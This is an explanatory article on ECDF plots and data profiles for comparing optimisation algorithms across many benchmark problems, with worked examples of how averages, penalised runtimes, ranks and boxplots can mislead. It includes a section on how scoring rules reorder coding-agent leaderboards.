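# ECDF plots for comparing algorithms across many benchmark problems, and why averaged results mislead

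## What does an ECDF plot of benchmark results show?

An empirical cumulative distribution function (ECDF) plot compares algorithms on a large set of test problems, with one curve for each algorithm. The horizontal axis usually shows the resources used, such as computing time, and the height of the curve at any point is the fraction of problems the algorithm solved with that amount or less. In a variant, the horizontal axis shows error, and the height is the fraction of problems on which the algorithm's error was at most that size.

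The plots became standard in numerical optimisation, the study of algorithms that search for the inputs that minimise a function. *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles* (Dolan and Moré, 2002) plotted each algorithm's computing time relative to the fastest algorithm's on every problem. *Benchmarking Derivative-Free Optimization Algorithms* (Moré and Wild, 2008) put the amount of computation itself on the axis, for users who can run only a limited amount. *COCO: A Platform for Comparing Continuous Optimizers in a Black-Box Setting* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016) describes a software platform for testing optimisers that uses the same kind of curve as a main display. In *The Problem with Assessing Statistical Methods*, Arnold and Loeppky (2015) urged statisticians to adopt the plot for their simulation studies. The idea is older than these papers. *Best Practices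 for Comparing Optimization Algorithms* (Beiranvand, Hare and Lucet, 2017) mentions a 1978 paper by Grishagin and a 2000 work by Strongin and Sergeyev, both apparently unknown to Dolan and Moré.

### From runs to a curve

A benchmark's *problems* are the test cases on which every algorithm runs. A *run* is one execution of an algorithm on a problem, and an algorithm that makes random choices needs several runs per problem, since a single run may be lucky. The *target* is the quality of result that counts as solving the problem, for instance a function value within 0.001 of the true minimum. The *runtime* is the amount of computation a run uses to first reach the target, and the *budget* is the most it may use. A run is *unsuccessful* if it uses up its budget or stops early without reaching the target. Hansen and colleagues leave the runtime of such a run undefined, but we still know it must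 be larger than the amount of computation the run used.

Runtime can be measured in units other than seconds. COCO counts function evaluations, the number of times the algorithm evaluates the function at some point, because this count does not depend on the computer, the programming language or the programmer's style. *Generalized Disjunctive Programming with Derivative-Free Configuration Search* (Lee, Kim and Bernal Neira, 2026) compares methods for designing chemical processes, where evaluating a single candidate design can require a computationally demanding optimisation or simulation. One of its measures of computational effort is the number of these subproblems that a method solves. However, Beiranvand and colleagues note that counting evaluations is unreasonable when the algorithm's internal work takes up most of the time.

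Given a list of results, the ECDF is

F(x) = (number of results ≤ x) / (number of results).

In an ECDF plot of runtimes, the denominator includes unsuccessful runs. Moré and Wild set the runtime of an unsuccessful run to infinity, so it counts in the denominator but never in the numerator, however large x becomes.

Suppose that two algorithms, A and B, each make one run on ten problems, with these runtimes in thousands of evaluations:

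| Problem | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 938 |
| B | 80 | 85 | 90 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 105 | 110 | 115 | 120 |

A's curve starts at zero. At x = 10 it steps up to 10%, because one of A's ten results is at most 10, so F(10) = 1/10. It steps up to 20% at x = 12 and continues rising until it reaches 90% at x = 60. It then stays flat until x = 938, because A takes more than fifteen times as long to solve another problem. B's curve stays at zero until x = 80 and then climbs steeply. At x = 100 it jumps from 40% to 60%, because two problems took exactly that long. It reaches 100% at x = 120.

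| Budget (thousands of evaluations) | Solved by A | Solved by B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0% |
| 25 | 50% | 0% |
| 60 | 90% | 0% |
| 80 | 90% | 10% |
| 100 | 90% | 60% |
| 115 | 90% | 90% |
| 120 | 90% | 100% |
| 938 | 100% | 100% |

The plot shows every result as its own step, or as part of a shared step where results tie, which is what Arnold and Loeppky like about it. However, it doesn't show which problem each result came from. If B's results were assigned to the problems in reverse order, so that it needed 120 on problem 1 and 80 on problem 10, its curve would look exactly the same. Readers have to go back to the table of results to find out which problem took A 938 thousand evaluations.

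### Two ways to read it

One way to read the plot is to choose a budget on the horizontal axis and find the height of each curve there, which is the fraction of problems solved within that budget. With 60 thousand evaluations per problem, A solves 90% of the problems and B solves none.

The plot can also be read across from the vertical axis. At any chosen fraction, each curve shows the budget that algorithm needs to solve that share of the problems. To solve half of them, A needs 25 and B needs 100, but to solve all of them, A needs 938 and B needs 120.

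Moré and Wild read their curves both ways. They ran three algorithms on 53 smooth problems and measured effort in units of n + 1 evaluations, where n is the number of variables. With 10 units, the NEWUOA algorithm solved almost 35% of the problems to a fairly strict target, while the other two each solved roughly 10%. To solve half of the problems, NEWUOA needed 20 units and the other two needed 35 and 55. The first comparison is useful to someone with a fixed limit on evaluations, and the second to someone still deciding how much computing to use.

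If the horizontal axis is logarithmic, as it usually is in COCO's plots, a horizontal gap of a given width between two curves represents the same speed factor wherever it occurs. The distance between 25 and 100, for instance, is log 100 − log 25 = log 4, the same as the distance between 10 and 40. In the example, A is eight times faster than B at a height of 10%, four times faster at 50% and about 1.9 times faster at 90%, but at 100% B is faster by a factor of nearly eight. No single factor describes the whole comparison, as one would if B's curve were A's curve shifted sideways.

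These factors may compare A and B on different problems. *COCO: Performance Assessment* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016) points out that the height of the curve refers to a fraction of the *easiest* problems, and that what is easy for A may be hard for B. The factor of four at 50% compares A's fifth-shortest runtime with B's fifth-shortest. In the example both happen to belong to problem 5, but the plot does not guarantee that.

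The height at which a curve ends is the fraction of problems that the algorithm solved within the full budget. If every run had been stopped at 200 thousand evaluations, A's run on problem 10 would have been unsuccessful, so A's curve would end at 90% and B's at 100%. Both curves would be unchanged up to that point, because a run that has not reached the target by 200 thousand evaluations has not reached it any earlier either. Beyond that point, the plot would show only that A solves at least 90% of the problems.

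The denominator also has to include unsuccessful runs. If the experimenter dropped A's unsuccessful run, A would have nine results, all at 60 or below, and its curve would reach 100% before B's rose above zero. A would then look better than B at every budget below 120 and never worse, only because its one failure was left out.

### Curves that cross

A's curve is above B's for budgets from 10 up to just below 115, and below it from 120 up to just below 938. Which algorithm is better therefore depends on the budget. A is the better choice at a budget of 60, while B is better for a user who has a budget of 120 and needs every problem solved.

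Curves also cross in real experiments. Hoos and Stützle (1998), in *Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms*, studied randomised search algorithms whose answers are always correct but whose runtimes vary by chance. They ran each algorithm many times on a single problem and plotted the ECDF of its runtimes, dividing by all runs, including those that failed. The formula is the same as in the ten-problem example, but it gives a fraction of runs instead of a fraction of problems. In one comparison, one algorithm's curve was higher up to about 120 search steps and then levelled off at a success rate near 9%, while the other's kept rising. They concluded that once two such curves cross, the outcome of the comparison depends entirely on the cutoff the experimenter chose.

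The crossing was also useful. Because the algorithm that levelled off was most effective early in a run, Hoos and Stützle calculated that restarting it about every 57 steps would make it about 24% faster than the other algorithm. The success rate at a late cutoff would not, on its own, have revealed this.

Recent comparisons of optimisers report similar reversals. In *Which Optimizer, At What Budget?* (2026), a tournament on software-engineering tasks, EZR did best among the single-objective methods with up to 50 evaluations, and DE took the lead as the budget grew. *REMBGO for Evaluation-Limited Optimization* (2026) ranks five optimisers over a range of budgets and finds that their order at around 1,000 evaluations differs from their order at very large budgets. Both studies rank the optimisers separately at each budget. Curves of the fraction of problems solved would also show how many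 more problems one optimiser solves than another.

How much of the curve a user needs depends on the application. When there is a hard deadline, as in robot control, Hoos and Stützle recommend using the probability of success by that deadline, which is the height of the curve at that point. When there is no time limit, the mean runtime may be enough for a rough description. If a solution loses value the later it arrives, they say the user needs the whole distribution.

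### Fixing the target or fixing the budget

The runtimes in an ECDF come from convergence plots, which show the best function value found so far on a single problem against the number of evaluations. Beiranvand and colleagues give an example of four methods, where one improves fastest at first but stalls after about 350 evaluations, while another starts very slowly and ends with the lowest value. Each plot is easy to read, but a benchmark with a hundred problems would need a hundred of them.

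An experimenter can get one number per run from a convergence plot by fixing either a target or a budget. A fixed target is a horizontal line on the plot, and the runtime is where the run first crosses it. A fixed budget is a vertical line, and the run's height at that line is the error it has reached. An ECDF can show either number, with runtime on the horizontal axis for a fixed target and error for a fixed budget.

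López-Ibáñez, Vermetten and colleagues (2024), in *Using the Empirical Attainment Function for Analyzing Single-objective Black-box Optimization Algorithms*, work with a function that contains both. For a budget t and a function value z, let

α(t, z) = the fraction of runs that found a value of z or lower within t evaluations.

When z is fixed and t varies, α is the ECDF of runtimes for the target z. When t is fixed and z varies, α is the ECDF of the values reached with the budget t. The two plots are slices through the same surface, so each omits information that the other contains.

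Hansen and colleagues nevertheless argue that fixing the target is better, and COCO uses this approach, because differences in runtime are easier to interpret than differences in error. If A reaches its target in a tenth of the evaluations that B needs, A is ten times faster. If A ends a fixed budget with half of B's error, it is unclear how much has been gained, because halving the error may take three more evaluations on one function and a million on another. The ratio of errors also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. For example, squaring a function whose minimum is zero turns errors of 0.1 and 0.2 into 0.01 and 0.04, so a twofold advantage becomes fourfold. An algorithm that only compares function values, without using their size, would search the squared function in exactly the same way, and its runtime would not change as long as the target was squared too.

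The argument is sound for the *size* of a difference, but a fixed budget is still useful, since "smaller error" tells a user with that budget which algorithm to prefer. Fixing the target also has drawbacks. López-Ibáñez and colleagues remark that the choice of target may seem somewhat arbitrary. If the target is too hard, most runs fail to reach it and yield only lower bounds on the runtime. A target defined by distance from the true minimum also requires knowing that minimum, which is unknown in many real applications, and Beiranvand and colleagues conclude that only a fixed budget will work in such cases. Moré and Wild avoided this problem by defining the target relative to the best value that any of the compared algorithms found, but adding a new algorithm to the comparison can then move the target for all the others.

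A fixed budget can also be too large. Two algorithms may both solve a problem for practical purposes long before the budget runs out, then finish with errors of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻³⁰. Hansen and colleagues consider it mostly unjustified to call the second algorithm better, and recommend setting a final target and recording when each run reaches it.

Fixing the target also lets the experimenter use one long run to assess every smaller budget, by checking whether the runtime was below it. This assumes that the algorithm would have behaved the same way if it had been given a smaller budget. Some algorithms adjust their search to the budget, exploring widely if they have many evaluations and narrowing down early if they have few. Tušar, Hansen and Brockhoff (2017) point out in *Anytime Benchmarking of Budget-Dependent Algorithms with the COCO Platform* that, for these algorithms, the left part of a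 curve from long runs does not describe what a short run would achieve, so the usual procedure should not be used.

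## Why can an average or a boxplot point to the wrong algorithm?

Researchers often reduce each algorithm's results to one number, an *aggregate score* such as the mean runtime, and rank the algorithms by it. A boxplot summarizes the results with five numbers. Both work well if an algorithm's runtimes are similar across problems. But on hard problems, runtimes can differ by factors of a hundred or more, and the ranking may then depend on one or two problems or on how the experimenter counts failures.

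### One slow problem can decide a mean

In the ten-problem example, B has a lower mean runtime than A (100 thousand evaluations against 120 thousand), but A is faster on nine of the ten problems, by factors between 1.9 and 8. A's mean is higher because it needed 938 thousand evaluations on problem 10, which is 78% of its total of 1.2 million. If A had needed 700 thousand there, still almost six times as many as B, it would have had the lower mean.

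A single result has much less influence on an ECDF than on a mean. Changing one of n results moves the curve up or down by at most 1/n at any budget. Problem 10 can therefore move A's curve by at most 10 percentage points, but its effect on A's mean has no limit.

Dolan and Moré object to averages and totals because a few of the hardest problems tend to dominate them. Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden (2022), in *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions*, give a more extreme example with 100 problems. One algorithm solves 99 of them in a second each and is still working on the last after ten days. Another works on every problem for ten days and solves none. Graham and colleagues expect most people to strongly prefer the first, but these results don't determine which algorithm has the lower mean. The first might need 100 years for its last problem, giving it a mean of about a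 year, while the second might solve every problem shortly after ten days, giving it a mean of little more than ten days.

### Unsuccessful runs have no runtime to average

Experimenters avoid such waits by stopping each run at a budget, but must then decide what to do with the unsuccessful runs. Suppose the budget in the example is 500 thousand evaluations, so that A fails on problem 10 and B still solves every problem.

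| Treatment of problem 10 | Mean of A | Mean of B |
|---|---|---|
| No budget, A runs until it succeeds | 120 | 100 |
| Left out for both algorithms | 29.1 | 97.8 |
| A's failure counts as the budget (500) | 76.2 | 100 |
| A's failure counts as twice the budget (1,000) | 126.2 | 100 |
| A's failure counts as ten times the budget (5,000) | 526.2 | 100 |

An experimenter could use these runs to report that A is slightly slower than B, more than three times faster, or more than five times slower. But A's ECDF up to 500 is the same in every row.

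Dolan and Moré argue that leaving out every problem on which some algorithm failed biases the comparison against the most robust algorithms, because it removes the problems that only those algorithms can solve. Penalizing failures instead avoids this bias, but they object that the size of the penalty is a subjective choice. They add that most researchers report the number of failures only in a footnote or a separate table.

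Penalties are nevertheless common. *ParamILS* (2014), on a tool that automatically tunes an algorithm's parameters, defines the *penalised average runtime* (PAR), which counts an unsuccessful run as k times the budget. *Algorithm Selection on a Meta Level* (2021) lists PAR with k = 10 among the most common measures in research on choosing the best algorithm for each problem. The 2021 SAT Competition, a contest between programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true, used k = 2. Graham and colleagues point out that the choice of k is arbitrary.

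If T is the budget and f is the fraction of runs that failed, then

PAR-k = PAR-1 + (k − 1) · T · f.

In the example, f is 0.1 for A and 0 for B. Raising k by one therefore adds 50 to A's score and nothing to B's. B has the better score once k exceeds about 1.5.

The budget can also change the ranking. A solves the same nine problems with a budget of 200 as with 500, and B solves all ten with either. But A's PAR-2 rises from 66.2 to 126.2 with the larger budget, which moves A from first to second. Graham and colleagues note that a penalised score can also fall as the budget grows, because fewer runs fail. With a budget of 1,000, A solves problem 10 and its PAR-2 drops to 120.

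One safeguard is to report scores for several penalties side by side. *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026) does this for three methods on 240 problems, with a limit of 300 seconds. The methods solved 89, 175 and 213 problems, and their order is the same for k = 1, 2 and 10. The leading method has the lowest PAR-1 and the fewest failures, so a larger k can only extend its lead. The last method's score is 3.6 times the leader's at k = 1 and 5.3 times at k = 10. The paper also plots the number of problems solved within each running time, which requires no penalty.

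### Ranks and medians

Another remedy is to rank the algorithms on each problem and count how often each comes first. A then wins nine problems to one, and its 938 counts as a single loss. Dolan and Moré object that ranks discard the size of the difference. A would still win nine to one if it were only one evaluation faster on each of those nine problems.

Ranks can also depend on which other algorithms take part. In the MiniZinc Challenge, a competition between optimisation programs, an algorithm earns points in proportion to the number of algorithms it beats on each problem. *On the evaluation of (meta-)solver approaches* (2022) points out that adding or removing a competitor can therefore change the scores. Suppose P beats Q on three of five problems, and so leads by three points to two. Then a third algorithm, R, joins. R is slower than both on the three problems that P won, and on the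 other two it is slower than Q but faster than P. P now has six points and Q has seven, so Q leads, although neither P nor Q has changed.

The median is also insensitive to a single extreme result. It is 27.5 for A and 100 for B, but A's median would still be 27.5 if A had failed on its four slowest problems instead of one. *ParamILS* reports that, in preliminary experiments, choosing parameter settings by their median runtime produced settings that ran out of time on a large fraction of the problems, though fewer than half. Choosing by the mean gave good performance overall, including fairly competitive medians.

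### Identical boxplots, different results

A boxplot adds the quartiles, the minimum and the maximum to the median, but two algorithms can share all five numbers and still differ. Let X and Y have these runtimes on nine problems, each sorted from shortest to longest:

X = 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, 7, 7, 9

Y = 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, 7, 7, 9, 9

Take the third and seventh values as the quartiles. Both algorithms then have a minimum of 1, quartiles of 3 and 7, a median of 5 and a maximum of 9, so their boxplots are identical. Their ECDFs are not:

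| Budget | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by X | 2/9 | 4/9 | 6/9 | 8/9 | 9/9 |
| Solved by Y | 1/9 | 3/9 | 5/9 | 7/9 | 9/9 |

X has solved one more problem than Y at every budget from 1 up to just below 9. This is called *stochastic dominance*, which means that X's curve is nowhere below Y's and somewhere above it. Here the means show the difference, at about 4.6 for X and 5.4 for Y, but the boxplot does not.

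A boxplot can hide a larger difference on a bigger benchmark. It shows that a quarter of the results lie between the lower quartile and the median, but not where in that interval. One algorithm's results may cluster near the lower quartile and another's near the median. At a budget between the two clusters, the first algorithm has solved almost 50% of the problems and the second just over 25%.

Dolan and Moré found abrupt jumps between quartiles in their own data from four versions each of eleven applications in control and parameter estimation. The table gives times divided by the fastest algorithm's time, so 1 is the best possible value.

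| Algorithm | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOQO | 1 | 1 | 13.9 |
| MINOS | 1 | 2.4 | 4.3 |

LOQO has a better median than MINOS but a worse upper quartile. SNOPT's upper quartile, 12.6, is also better than LOQO's. The quartiles don't settle which algorithm is best, and they don't show how LOQO's ratio rises from 1 to 13.9. Every algorithm also failed on at least 8% of the problems, so a boxplot had no natural maximum to show.

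### How a few tasks decided a leaderboard

Aggregate scores have caused similar trouble in recent rankings of coding agents, which are language models that can edit and run software. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, audited the scoring of GSO and SWE-fficiency, two benchmarks in which agents try to make existing programs faster. In both, every task comes with a human expert's solution, and the agent's code has to run at least as fast as the expert's.

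*GSO* (2025) has 102 tasks, each with an expert's solution as the target. An agent's score is the percentage of tasks on which its code is correct and at least as fast as the expert's. This is the fraction of problems solved at a single target, so an agent gets no credit for coming close.

Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-fficiency*, wanted a score that would keep rising after agents overtook the experts. For each of their 498 tasks they compute a speedup ratio (SR), the agent's speedup divided by the expert's. An SR of 0.5 means that the agent's program takes twice as long as the expert's. The final score is the harmonic mean of the ratios,

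score = 498 / (sum over all tasks of 1 / max(SR, 0.001)).

The floor of 0.001 is too low for its purpose, which was to stop ratios near zero from dominating the score. A task on which the agent matches the expert adds 1/1 = 1 to the sum, and a task with an SR of 0.5 adds 2. A task with an SR at or below the floor adds 1/0.001 = 1,000, about twice as much as 498 matched tasks together. An agent that matched the expert on 497 tasks and fell to the floor on one would score 498/1,497, or about 0.33.

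Success on other tasks cannot make up for this. A program that runs ten times as fast as an expert's adds 0.1 units instead of 1, and no speedup can save more than 1 unit per task. Even if the agent's programs for the other 497 tasks were infinitely fast, its score could not exceed 498/1,000, or about 0.5.

An agent's SR can reach the floor even if the agent doesn't slow any program down. Ma and colleagues score a failed attempt as if the agent had left the program unchanged, so its SR is 1 divided by the expert's speedup. A failure adds 2 units if the expert doubled the program's speed, but 1,000 units if the expert made it at least 1,000 times faster. The largest expert speedup in the benchmark is about 249,000-fold.

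Chen and colleagues calculated each task's share of the sum for eight agents that appear on both leaderboards. The worst ten tasks, 2% of the benchmark, made up between 58.5% and 82.8% of the sum, depending on the agent. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score of the eight, 0.225. A single task with an SR of 0.00134 made up 33.6% of its sum, adding 746 to a total of about 2,213. If the agent had matched the expert on that task, its score would have been about 0.34.

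They then raised the floor to 0.5, so that no task could add more than 2 units. This limited the penalty, relative to matching the expert, to one unit, the same as the limit on the reward. Six of the eight agents changed rank, and 8 of the 28 pairs changed order.

| Agent | Rank with floor 0.001 | Rank with floor 0.5 | Tasks on which it beat the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 3 | 212 |
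| GPT-5 | 2 | 5 | 228 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 1 | 258 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 2 | 259 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 7 | 164 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 6 | 185 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7 | 4 | 235 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 8 | 38 |

Chen and colleagues argue that the leaderboard's order depends on how much one bad task is allowed to affect the result, and that readers can't see this dependence. They don't propose 0.5 as the correct floor.

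The official GSO and SWE-fficiency rankings disagree on 9 of the 28 pairs, and GPT-5 is seventh on one and second on the other. When Chen and colleagues applied GSO's rule to the SWE-fficiency results, the disagreements fell to 6. The scoring rule therefore accounts for some of the disagreement, and the rest must come from the tasks and what the agents did on them. Applying SWE-fficiency's rule to the GSO results increased the disagreements to 11.

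How much weight the harmonic mean gives one task depends on what the speedups are measured against. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerate Bench*, tested agents on 32 tasks of a similar kind but measured speedups relative to the original program. A failed attempt then counts as a speedup of 1 and adds only 1 to the sum of reciprocals behind the mean. On an early version of the benchmark, the agent Kimi K3 came eleventh of twelve by this measure. Liu and colleagues also tried dividing each speedup by the best that any agent had achieved on the task. On one task that Kimi K3 had failed, the best speedup was 89-fold, so the failure added 89 to its sum, about 59% of the total, and Kimi K3 dropped to last place.

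In the current version of Accelerate Bench, two averages of the same results name different winners. Claude Sonnet 5.5 saved 67.4% of the running time on average, against 59.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, but Opus has the higher geometric mean speedup, 3.94 against 3.83. The fraction of tasks on which each agent reached a given speedup shows how this is possible:

| Speedup of at least | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
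|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 100% | 84.4% |
| 2 | 71.9% | 68.8% |
| 5 | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| 10 | 12.5% | 15.6% |

Sonnet achieved a modest speedup more often than Opus did, but Opus more often achieved a tenfold speedup. Improving a speedup from 5 to 10 raises the share of running time saved only from 80% to 90%, whereas every doubling of a speedup raises the geometric mean by the same factor.

Part of Opus's deficit comes from three runs that its provider's safety system stopped, which count as failures. Without those three tasks, Opus's average rises to 65.6%. Sonnet's 67.4% covers all 32 tasks, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. The published figures imply that Sonnet saved about 68% on the same 29 tasks.

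### When the mean is the right figure

Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, defends averages, arguing that the time needed to do a given amount of work is the ultimate measure of performance. Someone who has to solve all ten problems in the example will use 1.2 million evaluations with A and 1 million with B. If that user wants to minimize total evaluations, B is the right choice, however many problems A wins. The mean is this total divided by ten. If some kinds of problem are more common in the user's work than in the benchmark, Smith recommends weighting them more heavily.

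The average must still be of the right quantity. In Smith's example, three computers run two programs that each perform 100 million arithmetic operations.

| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 (seconds) | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Program 2 (seconds) | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Total time (seconds) | 1,001 | 110 | 40 |
| Arithmetic mean of speeds (million operations per second) | 50.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
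| Harmonic mean of speeds (million operations per second) | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

Computer 1 has by far the highest average speed but takes 25 times as long as computer 3 to finish the work. The harmonic mean ranks the computers correctly because it equals the total number of operations divided by the total time.

Ma and colleagues cite Smith's article to support their use of the harmonic mean, but Smith also advises against dividing each result by a reference value before averaging, which SWE-fficiency does when it divides by the expert's speedup. Its score reflects total running time only if all of a user's tasks would take equally long with the experts' code.

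Severe failures may also deserve a heavy penalty. Chen and colleagues accept this as a reasonable choice for a benchmark, and object only that it makes the ranking hard to interpret. The penalty is less arbitrary if it reflects the extra work a failure would cause. Suppose a user stops A at 500 thousand evaluations and then gives the problem to B. Problem 10 takes 500 + 120 = 620 thousand evaluations, and the mean over all ten problems is 88.2 thousand, lower than for B alone. A's curve is flat after 60 thousand, which suggests switching earlier, and stopping A there brings the mean down to 44.2 thousand. That figure is optimistic, because the switching point was chosen and evaluated on the same ten results.

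Graham and colleagues generalise this idea. They show that, under a few assumptions about rational choice, a user should assign a value to each possible runtime and choose the algorithm with the highest average value. If all solutions before a deadline are equally good and later ones are worthless, the average value is the height of the ECDF at the deadline. Ranking by PAR-k, a penalised average, is equivalent to valuing a runtime t within the budget T at 1 − t/(kT), and a failure at zero. A solution that arrives just as the budget runs out is then worth nothing if k = 1, half as much as an instant solution if k = 2, and 90% as much if k = 10. With a budget of 500, A is better for a user whose values match k = 1, and B is better for users whose values match k = 2 or k = 10.

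Users may not know their own values this precisely. *Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* (Graham, Rojas Velez and Leyton-Brown, 2025) therefore also investigates which values would make a given algorithm the best choice, using runtimes from the SAT Competition.

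## How does a data profile show what a given budget buys?

Moré and Wild call their version of the runtime ECDF a *data profile*. They study derivative-free optimisation, in which an algorithm can evaluate the function at any point but gets no information about its slope there. The function is often a simulation that solves a set of equations, sometimes with old or proprietary code, and numerical noise in its output makes derivatives unreliable. Each evaluation takes a lot of computation, so the budget is a number of evaluations and may be small. Moré and Wild write in *Derivative-Free Optimization Solvers*, a conference abstract on the same work, that users with such problems want the largest reduction in function value that the budget allows.

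### A target relative to the best value found

Many earlier benchmarks counted a run as successful when a quantity inside the algorithm, such as its step size, became small enough. Moré and Wild wanted a test based on function values alone. Let x0 be the starting point, which is the same for every algorithm, and let fL be the lowest value that any compared algorithm found within the budget. The largest reduction anyone achieved is then f(x0) − fL. A point x passes the test if it achieves at least a share 1 − τ of that reduction:

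f(x0) − f(x) ≥ (1 − τ)(f(x0) − fL).

Rearranging gives the usual form,

f(x) ≤ fL + τ(f(x0) − fL).

The right-hand side is the target, and the tolerance τ, between 0 and 1, sets how strict it is. If f(x0) = 100 and fL = 0, the target is 10 for τ = 0.1 and 0.001 for τ = 10⁻⁵. Let t be an algorithm's runtime in evaluations.

A small τ is less demanding than it looks. For a bowl-shaped quadratic function with fL at its true minimum, Moré and Wild prove that passing the test is equivalent to reducing the gradient to √τ times its starting length, with length measured in a way that accounts for the function's curvature. The distance to the minimum shrinks by the same factor, so τ = 10⁻⁴ still leaves 1% of the original distance. They describe even τ = 10⁻⁵ as mild compared with the usual gradient-based tests.

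Other researchers had used the same inequality with fL set to an accurate estimate of the true minimum. Moré and Wild object that when evaluations take a lot of computation, every algorithm may fail to get close enough to pass, which would leave every curve at zero. With their choice of fL, at least one algorithm passes on every problem, whatever τ is. But a problem can then count as solved even though no algorithm has made much progress on it. If every algorithm stalls at 60 on a function that starts at 100 and has a true minimum of 0, then fL is 60, the target for τ = 0.1 is 64, and they all pass.

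The test doesn't depend on the units in which f is measured. If af + b replaces f, with a > 0, the condition becomes

af(x) + b ≤ afL + b + τ(af(x0) − afL).

Subtracting b and dividing by a gives back the original condition, so the same points pass. By contrast, a fixed target such as "within 0.001 of the minimum" would become a thousand times looser if the experimenter switched from grams to kilograms. Other changes of scale do affect the test. With f(x0) = 1, fL = 0 and τ = 0.1, a point with value 0.2 fails, but squaring the function changes that value to 0.04, and the point passes.

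### Counting in units of n + 1 evaluations

Moré and Wild considered a plain ECDF of t unrealistic for a benchmark with problems of different sizes, because in their experience the number of evaluations tends to grow with the number of variables, n. They therefore divide each runtime by n + 1. The data profile of an algorithm is

d(α) = (number of problems with t/(n + 1) ≤ α) / (number of problems).

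The unit comes from the simplest way to estimate a gradient. An algorithm evaluates the function at a point and at n more points, each shifted slightly along a different one of the n variables. Dividing each change in value by the size of the shift gives the n slopes, so the estimate takes n + 1 evaluations. Moré and Wild call this unit a simplex gradient and use it for every algorithm, including those that never estimate a gradient this way.

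A run that solves a 9-variable problem in 200 evaluations uses 200/10 = 20 units. A run that solves a 49-variable problem in 1,000 evaluations also uses 1,000/50 = 20 units, so both problems enter the curve at α = 20. Without the scaling, only the smaller problem would count as solved at a budget of 200 evaluations.

To use the plot, a reader has to convert their own budget to a value of α. A budget of 400 evaluations corresponds to α = 50 for a problem with 7 variables, but only α = 10 for one with 39. The curve's height at that α is the fraction of problems solved across the whole benchmark, including problems much smaller or larger than the reader's.

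### Three algorithms on three kinds of problem

Moré and Wild tested three algorithms that work in different ways:

- NEWUOA fits a quadratic model to values at 2n + 1 points and searches for the model's minimum in a region around its best point.
- NMSMAX is a version of the Nelder–Mead method, which keeps n + 1 points and repeatedly moves or contracts them.
- APPSPACK tries steps in a pattern of directions and moves as soon as one of them gives a lower value.

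The benchmark had 53 problems with 2 to 12 variables, built from 22 functions in the widely used CUTEr collection. Each function has several components, and in the smooth version of a problem, the algorithms minimise the sum of their squares. The noisy version multiplies this sum by a rapidly oscillating factor that differs from 1 by at most 0.001. The piecewise-smooth version adds up absolute values instead of squares, which creates kinks where the derivative doesn't exist.

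Every run had a budget of 1,300 evaluations, enough for 100 units on the largest problems. All three algorithms started from the same point with the same initial step size, and Moré and Wild effectively switched off their stopping rules. They drew data profiles for τ = 10⁻¹, 10⁻³, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷, but discuss percentages only for 10⁻⁵:

| Version | Most problems solved by any algorithm within 100 units | Second place |
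|---|---|---|
| Smooth | about 90% | NMSMAX |
| Noisy | almost 70% | NMSMAX |
| Piecewise-smooth | no more than 40% | APPSPACK |

On the smooth problems, NEWUOA solved the most problems at every budget and at all four tolerances. At 10 units, it had solved more than three times as many as either NMSMAX or APPSPACK. By 100 units, NMSMAX was less than 10 percentage points behind, but APPSPACK still trailed by more than 25. The choice between NEWUOA and NMSMAX therefore matters most to users with small budgets.

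NEWUOA also led at almost every budget and tolerance on the other two versions, though by less on the piecewise-smooth problems. Its lead on the noisy problems is more surprising, because NEWUOA builds its model from the function values, while NMSMAX and APPSPACK only compare them and so are seldom affected by a little noise. But the noise in this test was fairly mild, since it is proportional to the function's value and, on a problem whose minimum is zero, shrinks as an algorithm approaches the solution. Moré and Wild expect NEWUOA to do worse when random noise is about as large as the accuracy required.

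They used default settings and caution that other settings could change the results. NMSMAX, for example, performs much worse if its initial points are close together. They also ran APPSPACK on a single processor, although its designers intended it to evaluate many points in parallel.

None of the three algorithms estimates a full gradient by finite differences and passes it to a standard gradient-based method. *On the Numerical Performance of Derivative-Free Optimization Methods Based on Finite-Difference Approximations* (Shi, Xuan and colleagues, 2021) compares NEWUOA with such a method, L-BFGS, on problems with up to 300 variables. L-BFGS needed fewer evaluations on most problems without noise, but NEWUOA was more efficient and more accurate when there was noise, though not by a wide margin. *OptiProfiler* (Huang, Ragonneau and Zhang, 2026) compares NEWUOA with Nelder–Mead and a related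 finite-difference method, BFGS, on problems with up to 50 variables. NEWUOA was generally the best of the three under six conditions, including noise. Its advantage over Nelder–Mead has therefore held up well, but its advantage over finite-difference methods seems to depend on the problems and the software.

### Solving sooner or solving more

Moré and Wild use an invented example to show how data profiles differ from performance profiles, which divide each runtime by the fastest algorithm's runtime on the same problem. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems. Algorithm C solves only 40 of them, in 10 units each, and algorithm D solves only the other 60, in 50 units each.

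| Budget in units | Solved by C | Solved by D |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | 0% | 0% |
| From 10 to just below 50 | 40% | 0% |
| 50 or more | 40% | 60% |

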